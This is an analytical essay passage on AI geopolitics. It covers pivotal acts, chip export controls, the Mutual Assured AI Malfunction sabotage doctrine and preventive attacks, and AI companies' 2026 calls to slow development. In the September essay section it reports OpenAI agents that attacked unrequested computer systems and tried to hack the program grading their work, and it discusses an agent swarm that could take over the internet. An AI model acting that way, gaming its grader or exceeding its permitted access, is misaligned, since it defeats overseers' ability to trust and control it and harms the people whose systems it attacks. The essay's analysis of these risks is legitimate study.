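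A group could plan a pivotal act without wanting to rule, but it would need an AI able to overpower all other developers and the governments protecting them, which amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. A group that wanted to rule would build the same system, so outsiders would learn a group's motive only when they could no longer resist.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in "'Pivotal Act' Intentions: Negative Consequences and Fallacious Arguments" (2022) that a group does harm merely by intending a pivotal act, long before anyone can carry it out. Other laboratories have to treat the group as a threat, so they trust it less and have more reason to race.

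The threat of being shut down can lead a rival laboratory to skip safety tests. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 points to the laboratory, finishing second is worth 6, and skipping the tests would raise its chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%. Skipping them would gain it 1.2 points on average, but the added risk of an accident would lose it 2, so it runs the tests. If it then learns that the winner plans to shut it down, finishing second is worth nothing. Skipping the tests would now gain it 3 points on average, which outweighs the accident risk, so it skips them.

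In a follow-up, "Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes" (2022), Critch distinguished the result from the method. The world may need to reach a point where nobody builds a dangerous AI, but that doesn't mean a single laboratory has to bring this about alone.

In "Towards More Cooperative AI Safety Strategies" (2024), former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking, meaning that its strategies tend to increase its power whatever its members want. The world has strong defences against people who seem to be gathering power, so he expected such strategies to provoke resistance, and thought some already had. He suggested putting more effort into legitimacy, for instance by informing the public. If he is right, a safety group can't avoid the backlash just by proving that it means well, because people are reacting to its power.

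Defenders of pivotal acts can reply that waiting for consent may be fatal. If Yudkowsky's two-year estimate is right, the last chance to act could pass while diplomats are still negotiating, and resentment matters less than survival. This reply is sound if the group is right about the danger and can control its own AI. But Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to make such a powerful system do what its builders intend. A group that wrongly believed it had solved this problem would cause the catastrophe itself, and the unilateralist's curse implies that the most overconfident group is the most likely to try.

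Yudkowsky later called on governments to halt frontier AI development by international agreement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes his 2023 article in *Time*, which said the signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. That is a frightening amount of force, but an agreement would also bind the states that enforce it, and everyone could read its terms before anyone acted.

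### Chip export controls

Governments already slow other countries' AI by less violent means. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machinery for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, and in December 2024 it added the fast memory that AI chips need. The rules also apply to many foreign companies that use American technology, including the Taiwanese firms that make most of the chips.

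Since then Washington has both tightened and loosened the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay just within the rules. A few months later it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences for the stronger H200 case by case. Exporters had to have the chips independently tested in the United States, and could send China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers. The government would also collect 25%. Sales of Nvidia's newest chips remained banned.

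The Commerce Department said in 2022 that China was using advanced chips for weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and for human rights abuses. Three weeks before the first rules appeared, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a wider reason, saying that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A limit based on keeping a lead, rather than on the danger of what a chip can do, has to change whenever the leader's own chips improve, even if older chips are no more or less dangerous than before.

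Chinese officials saw the controls as containment. The foreign ministry accused Washington of trying to preserve its technological hegemony, and in March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. Beijing also complained to the World Trade Organization. Sullivan replied that the measures were narrow and were not a technology blockade.

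One of the tests from the shrimp dispute was whether the state that restricted others also restricted its own producers. This test supports the Chinese reading, because the United States does not limit how much computing power its own companies may use to train a model. American officials could reply that they fear what China's army would do with the models, and that American companies pose no such threat. That security argument is coherent, but to accept it, China would have to agree that only China's army is dangerous.

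The government's share of the revenue is hard to explain by either motive. A government that thought the H200 would help China build weapons would be unlikely to allow its sale in return for a commission, and so would one determined to keep the largest possible lead. Some officials defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing seems to have taken that possibility seriously, because it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 when sales resumed.

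Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the export controls on chips should be stricter. In "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" (2025), he wrote that the aim was to keep China from military dominance, and that everyone should still share in AI's benefits for science and medicine. He also wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. He thought they might turn this into a commanding and long-lasting lead, because AI can help build better AI.

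Anthropic also wants democracies to stay ahead. In "Securing America's Compute Advantage" (2025), it supported tighter controls to preserve the American lead in computing power. Preventing Chinese dominance is a different goal from securing a democratic lead, because rough equality would achieve only the first. A large enough lead would itself be a decisive strategic advantage. Amodei argues that it matters who holds the lead, because democracies are less likely to use it for repression. This is a serious argument, especially for people who can vote in those democracies. Chinese citizens can't, so a leader in Beijing has little reason to find it reassuring.

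Amodei also argued in "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) that by slowing autocracies, the controls give democracies a buffer they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. Outsiders can check this claim more easily than most, by seeing whether American companies take longer over safety as their lead grows. If they hurry just as much as before, the lead is serving some other purpose. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so its position raises the same question of self-interest as the September 2026 call to slow AI.

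Controls would be easier to defend if they targeted actors that China also fears. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to track AI chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, to keep the chips from terrorists and small pariah states. The great powers could cooperate on this without either falling behind the other.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

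Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on threats to restrain the great powers themselves. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither superpower dared attack because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the United States and China are already in roughly this position, and that governments should work to keep it stable.

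The trigger for sabotage is a rival's race towards a strategic monopoly, which would let it dictate terms to all other states. The race might take the form of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems with little human involvement. If the rival loses control of the result, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it gains the monopoly. Other states have reason to act in both cases, so they don't have to predict the outcome or judge the rival's motive. A state that raced to superintelligence purely to protect the world would face the same sabotage as one that wanted to rule it.

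Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of how the sabotage could escalate:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and get into their devices and buildings.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly steal the model, make chips fail more often, or spoil the training so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks delete code or disable data centres and the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons physically destroy those sites.
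5. The attacker strikes many data centres at once, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Their model for the quieter steps is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

The threat is meant to deter because a data centre is much easier to attack than to defend. A data centre above ground cannot be protected against hypersonic missiles. Building it deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. A state that expects to lose its project before finishing it has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the resulting stalemate will postpone superintelligence and give the rivals a reason to agree on inspections.

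*Superintelligence Strategy* does not assume that the stalemate between rival states will maintain itself. It recommends that states tell one another how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a small cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends that they build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Fortifying a data centre would have the same drawback as Reagan's missile shield, because a state might want the protection in order to finish a bid for dominance without interference. The paper also calls for inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is creating a forbidden model, so that nobody sabotages a site that merely runs a chatbot.

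### Thresholds, visibility and escalation

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their objections and adds others.

He sees no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. In his view, superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single step will look like a grab for power. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence and finds that MAIM lacks the clear red line that deterrence needs. A determined state could exploit this by adding computing power a little at a time.

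Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects replies to this and other objections. One is that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is more cautious than if it knew nobody would shoot. Saboteurs would also probably start with small attacks, which would show the target roughly where the line was. These replies explain how a state might be deterred without a clear line, but they are less help to outsiders, who still can't tell whether a saboteur was enforcing a limit or inventing one to suit itself.

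States also struggle to tell how far a rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A state could miss such a breakthrough. It could also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

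Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if rivals are rarely close to superintelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of being close in a given year, and a spy agency raises the alarm in 80% of such cases and in 10% of harmless ones. If a government attacked on every alarm, the danger would be real in only about 30% of its attacks.

Inspections would help, but spying creates another problem, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal it too. Delaney is more hopeful that rivals will be able to see each other's progress. He expects the final acceleration to take months or years rather than days, and thinks American security is probably too weak to stop China from following it. He adds that even a government that sees everything a project is doing may misjudge what the finished system could do.

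The RAND critics worry most about escalation. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the larger threats aren't believable. A state that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block the attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what the critics call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because MAIM depends on striking first, which the certainty of retaliation made pointless in the nuclear case.

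*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage it could not overcome. Governments would probably threaten to sabotage a rival's AI whether or not anyone recommended it, so it makes sense to look for measures that keep such threats stable. This is a good reason to discuss escalation in advance, but a weaker one for treating sabotage as a policy, since a doctrine may also encourage a government that would otherwise have hesitated.

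The sabotage might also delay the rival only briefly. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year because factories keep delivering more. If an attack destroys 90% of the chips but leaves the factories alone, the country recovers its original number in about eleven months. It reaches twice that number only about six months later than it would have without the attack. A longer delay would require attacks on the factories, many of which are in Taiwan, or repeated attacks on new data centres, and both make a wider war more likely.

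Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that such threats or attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. This is the product of three probabilities: 70% that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, 60% that China would then sabotage the project, and 60% that the United States would back down. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they illustrate how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely.

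Mazarr would rather see the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI. He thinks there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough, so his strategy relies mainly on resilience, including dispersing and defending AI infrastructure and preparing society to withstand harm from AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want more resilient AI infrastructure, which they hope will deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

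### The risk of preventive attack

A government could attack a rival's AI without having a doctrine for doing so. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when the prospect of AGI might tempt a government to attack. Like Fearon's declining state, the attacker would fear that nothing could hold its rival to a promise of restraint in the future. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the study's four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

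A leader might use a simple rule to decide whether to attack a rival's AI project. Let *q* be the leader's confidence that the rival's AI will bring decisive power, *h* the chance that the rival would then use that power against the leader's country, and *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this. If *L* is the loss to be avoided and *c* is the loss from attacking, the leader attacks when *q* × *h* × *s* × *L* is greater than *c*.

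| Situation (loss 100, cost 20) | *h* | *s* | Leader attacks if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict possible, data centres exposed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Conflict certain, data centres exposed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Conflict possible, data centres dispersed | 0.5 | 0.3 | Never |

The rule does not include the technology's actual power. A leader who is 90% sure that the rival's AI will be decisive attacks in the first situation, even if the AI would have turned out to be little better than the last one, but a leader who is 30% sure waits in all three, even if defeat is a year away. So the decision to attack depends more on leaders' beliefs about AI than on its real effects, although the real effects determine whether the decision was a mistake.

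In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. But Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible.

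Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that war over AGI is unlikely, but they find an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. The rule above may help explain this difference. A state that already has AGI has seen what AGI can do, so it may be more confident, and AGI may also make its attack easier and more likely to succeed.

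This finding makes motive hard to judge. The most likely attacker would be in the same position as the nuclear state that bombs its rival's reactor. It could say, perhaps sincerely, that a second, less careful AGI would endanger everyone, but the attack would also leave it with the only AGI.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AI may become are better prepared for it, but they may also be more willing to attack a rival. On this view, even a sincere warning about AI can raise the risk of war. A government would be especially dangerous if it heard about the power of AI but not about how little an attack might achieve. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* adds that uncertainty may make the pressure to act especially strong, or may discourage leaders from taking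 great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Exercises give some evidence of how people behave under this pressure. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants responded to a Chinese crash programme and then to an American company that claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Those who thought whoever came first would gain a large advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. Players face no real consequences, so they may attack more readily than a president would, but both results fit the view that expectations about AI drive the decision.

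RAND also published a mathematical model in 2026, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but in a single round each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The single-round result depends on treating the rivalry as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side most wants to sabotage a rival that holds back. If both sides had the preferences of Jervis's Stag Hunt, cooperation could last as long as each trusted the other enough.

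### What an outsider could tell

To judge whether one of these measures is protective, an outsider can look for conduct that would hinder a state or company seeking dominance.

| Measure | What an outsider could check | How well it separates the motives |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | Whether the group gives up its system afterwards | Hardly at all, because the evidence comes too late |
| Chip export controls | Whether the limits follow danger or the size of the lead, and whether they apply at home | Partly |
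| Secret sabotage | Nothing while it stays secret | Not at all |
| Declared threat of sabotage | Whether the state accepts the same limit and inspections | Fairly well, if it could have gone further |
| Attack to preserve a monopoly | Whether the attacker stops its own project or shares control of it | Well, but few attackers would do it |
| Enforcement of a treaty | Whether the terms are public and bind the enforcers | Well, if the most powerful members also comply |

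In nearly every case, the most useful evidence of protective intent is whether the actor holds its own AI to the same limit it imposes on others. A state that only wants to prevent a dangerous AI can accept that limit, while one that wants dominance has to break it or exempt itself.

Halting one's own AI project is stronger evidence of protective intent when the state leading the race does it than when a state that is behind does. Suppose a leading state would halt with a probability of 0.5 if its motive were protective and 0.05 if it sought to dominate. A halt would then raise an undecided observer's confidence that the motive is protective from 50% to 91%. For a state that expects to lose the race, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.5, because a halt for everyone benefits it whatever its motive. A halt would then raise the observer's confidence only to 58%. China could therefore offer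 to stop at the same point as the United States and still be distrusted in Washington, while an American offer would be much harder to attribute to other motives.

Chip controls could pass more of this test than they do now. If Washington published the dangerous uses it wanted to prevent, based the limits on them and kept those limits fixed as American chips improved, China would have less reason to call the controls containment. The controls would still slow China more than the United States, so a suspicious Chinese official might think Washington had chosen its list of dangers to justify slowing China. A limit on the largest training runs in both countries would be better evidence of protective intent, because American companies would have the most to lose from it.

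Secret sabotage is the hardest case because the secrecy that makes it less likely to start a war also hides it from anyone who might judge it. A ruined training run may look like an ordinary technical failure, in which case other governments don't have to judge the attack, just as they didn't have to when Israel stayed silent about Al Kibar. But if the sabotage were discovered years later, the saboteur would have to show what it had known at the time, and by then the saboteur might have the most powerful AI in the world.

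## AI developers' calls for restraint and the charge of self-interest

A company that slows its own work attacks nobody, so it doesn't need the kind of justification a state needs to bomb a reactor. But if it says it is slowing down to protect everyone, others may suspect that the limits it proposes will hold back its competitors more than itself. In 2026 this suspicion fell mainly on Anthropic, which many people thought was ahead when it asked the whole industry to slow down.

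### Holding back the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software, and decided not to offer it to the public. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. In June Amodei wrote that the model had proved AI to be a tool of national strategic importance.

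Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, dismissed warnings about Anthropic's Mythos model as fear-based marketing. As a competitor, he had a reason to dismiss them, and five months later he was giving similar warnings about OpenAI's own models. His objection still has some merit, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how good it is. Restricting access cost Anthropic sales but gave its chosen partners, many of them already very powerful, a head start over companies that had to wait.

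The restriction was also short. In June, The Decoder reported that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the Mythos class. By December, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) listed Mythos 5.2 among the models customers were using. A company might lift such a restriction because it was meant to protect people and defenders had caught up, or because it was meant to attract publicity and the company now wanted the revenue. Outsiders could more easily tell which if the company announced beforehand what defenders had to achieve before a general release, and let someone else decide whether they had achieved it.

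### The September essay

During the summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the industry was "gambling with our lives", and called for a pause.

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the behavior of the OpenAI agents, which had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no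 better could take over the entire internet. He added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei had thought that earlier proposals for a pause, in 2023, made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believed that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He called his plan "pacing the frontier" and stressed that it did not mean halting the training of models. It had three steps:

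1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because the law restricts such agreements between competitors.
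3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Evaluators make it possible to check a promise to slow down, but they don't slow anything down by themselves. Anthropic had not yet made such a promise, and the other two steps depended on rivals and governments.

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machinery for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. As in his earlier essays, he wanted the controls to let American companies slow down without losing their lead. But he wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

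Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied within hours that "Dario is right", and Altman committed OpenAI to similar outside evaluators within a day. A company that is behind may welcome a slowdown because the leader slows too, so this support may be weaker evidence than it would normally be from rivals, who have no wish to help the leader. Musk's company SpaceX was also a supplier to Anthropic, which was paying it about $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

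Employees had somewhat less to gain. Fist and Khan describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 people from every American frontier company asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Many signatories presumably own shares that a real slowdown could make less valuable. But the letter asked for the means to slow down later, so signing it put little of that money at risk.

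### Opposite readings in Beijing and Washington

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). According to Stan, the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", although a company executive had written it and Trump's government rejected much of its argument. An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook.

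The newspaper cited Anthropic's conduct to support this reading. The company had agreed to spend $35 billion on computing power from one supplier, $45 billion from another and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. It was also preparing to go public at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and the essay appeared the day after news of those plans. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that no company will really slow down, because each wants the others to stop while it keeps going.

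The computing contracts are useful evidence of how much slowing Anthropic had in mind, but they don't show that it was insincere. The same computers can serve existing customers and run safety research, and Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. The argument about timing is weaker. Zhang Xiaorong, a Beijing researcher, told *Global Times* that the call for a slowdown would let Anthropic present disappointing revenue growth as responsible leadership. On that theory, any result counts against the company, because strong growth shows that it never slowed down and weak growth shows that it needed an excuse.

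Chinese state media would probably have condemned any American plan that included chip controls, and Chinese developers compete with Anthropic, so Beijing's hostility is weak evidence about Anthropic's motive. But people with no stake in defending China had a similar concern about the plan. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power required for frontier AI.

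President Trump objected for nearly the opposite reason, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China. His government had its own interest in speed, because AI had been driving much of the country's economic growth. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said laboratories should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves.

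Beijing thought the plan would hold China back and Trump thought such warnings would help China, but these opposing complaints don't show that the plan was fair to both sides. A slowdown could cost the American economy some growth and still leave American companies further ahead of Chinese ones. Both governments would then have reason to complain, and the companies would benefit.

### The cartel and the moat

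Domestic critics accused the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials that should restrain it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". This charge is narrower than Beijing's because cartels are formed for profit rather than dominance, though a large enough lead in AI might bring both.

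The columnist Erick Erickson developed Sacks's argument in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026), which he says Anthropic's model Claude mostly wrote. His main evidence is that Amodei wanted the government to mediate or permit talks between the companies "for antitrust reasons". Competitors who agree to slow down are agreeing to limit what they produce, which antitrust law usually forbids. But an honest company would also need permission for such talks, and a company planning a secret cartel would be unlikely to publish the request. Erickson's better point is that government approval can make a cartel stronger. He says the board that regulated American airlines approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

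Audits may also protect established companies from new competitors. An audit programme that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, but 20% if it is $100 million. A law could avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers whose models are not dangerous. Whether large companies support such exemptions is therefore a fair test of what they want from the law.

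Erickson also noticed that some of Anthropic's early investors fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have done both. This may be a coordinated campaign, but someone who feared AI might well invest in the company that seemed most careful and also support calls for stricter rules. The economist Bruce Yandle described a more general version of this pattern in 1983, when he wrote that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The bootleggers profited from the bans, but that did not make the Baptists insincere or the bans bad policy.

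### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, says he believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says. But he objects that all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise them if they get in its way. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf thinks the government should use its existing powers to make companies pay for the harm they cause, instead of letting them design their own supervision.

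This objection doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, just as the objection to Stardust's plans to cool the Earth doesn't depend on whether its particles are safe. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a related complaint about who decides which risks get discussed. She told the Associated Press that talk of threats to humanity suits the companies better than talk of present harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war.

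The companies replied mainly by pointing to their records. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson says the company has called for regulation for several years, and Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI notes that her company recently paused the training of its most advanced models. A long record makes it less likely that Anthropic invented its concern to help sell shares, but a company could also have wanted favourable rules for years. OpenAI's pause could be better evidence, because the company may have given something up by stopping. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the pause lasted and whether the company would have stopped anyway to repair a fault.

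Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, to do what its mission required. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz shares Amodei's fears about AI but often criticises the company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases it had less choice than outsiders could see.

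### The White House accord

On 29 September, days after the report of his remark about a hoax, Trump signed an agreement with the companies on what he now called "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

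The accord's commitments were voluntary. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the parties regarded the accord as morally binding, but Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* explains that it creates no legal rules. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety and supported the rapid construction of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

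The companies gave up little by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence of a protective motive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourselves. These terms are far less restrictive than Amodei's proposal to limit the speed of progress. Meta's participation counts a little against the theory that Anthropic and OpenAI were protecting themselves from competitors, since Erickson thought Meta had the most to lose from their rules. But the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does, the largest companies will have helped write rules that later bind newcomers.

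### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

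Safety advocates were some of the draft's harshest critics. In Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. He finds Anthropic's draft weaker in several ways:

- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the judge would not defer to the department or to the evaluators who had examined it.
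- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The draft would override some state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could not set stricter standards later, so any improvement would need another act of Congress.

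Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. This omission matters most for unlikely disasters. A model with a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected cost of $5 billion. If blocking it would cost the developer and its customers $2 billion, the government should block it, but a judge who concentrates on the $2 billion may hesitate.

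Anthropic defended the substance of the draft. A spokesperson said the company had been openly advocating the same proposals since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, said that congressional offices had wanted to see the proposals as a bill, and that the ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to include. He said the risk thresholds came from California law, though he admitted that they probably needed another look. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace safety, and to apply a meaningful standard so that officials could not abuse the power to halt a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also promised to rewrite the part on state laws,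 which it called "not precise enough".

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Cimino's comparison because ordinary workplace dangers are limited, while an advanced AI may do harm that nobody can undo. He wants the government to be able to block a model before arguing about it in court. He thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

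Like the cable about the Chagos reserve, the draft was private, and private documents are often better evidence of motive than public essays. But it was also a proposal for Congress to vote on, so it probably included compromises. Cimino noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not also restrain regulation. Their reluctance explains part of the draft's weakness, but the FRONTIER Act already had sponsors from both parties, which makes it harder to argue that only a weak bill could win support. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research.

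Hashim also suggests self-protection as a motive, distinct from concern for the public or a wish to dominate. The Trump administration had already targeted Anthropic, and a company that expects hostile treatment has reason to make it hard for officials to block its models. Anthropic may sincerely fear dangerous AI and still fear this administration more. A safety law shaped by that fear would leave later administrations with the same limited powers.

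### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company had postponed the main training run for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security, including several senior people who had worked on making models more capable. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

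Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training. Amodei recommended a law requiring at least 60 days, which would restrict his company much more than its voluntary promise did. The difference gives some idea of how much restraint he thinks is practical for a company whose rivals remain free to continue.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei now said that the law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. These positions answered the main complaint about the leaked bill's treatment of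 state laws, as well as Erickson's complaint that the September essay had ignored liability. The company may have changed its mind or merely retreated under pressure, but Congress can now hold it to what Amodei wrote.

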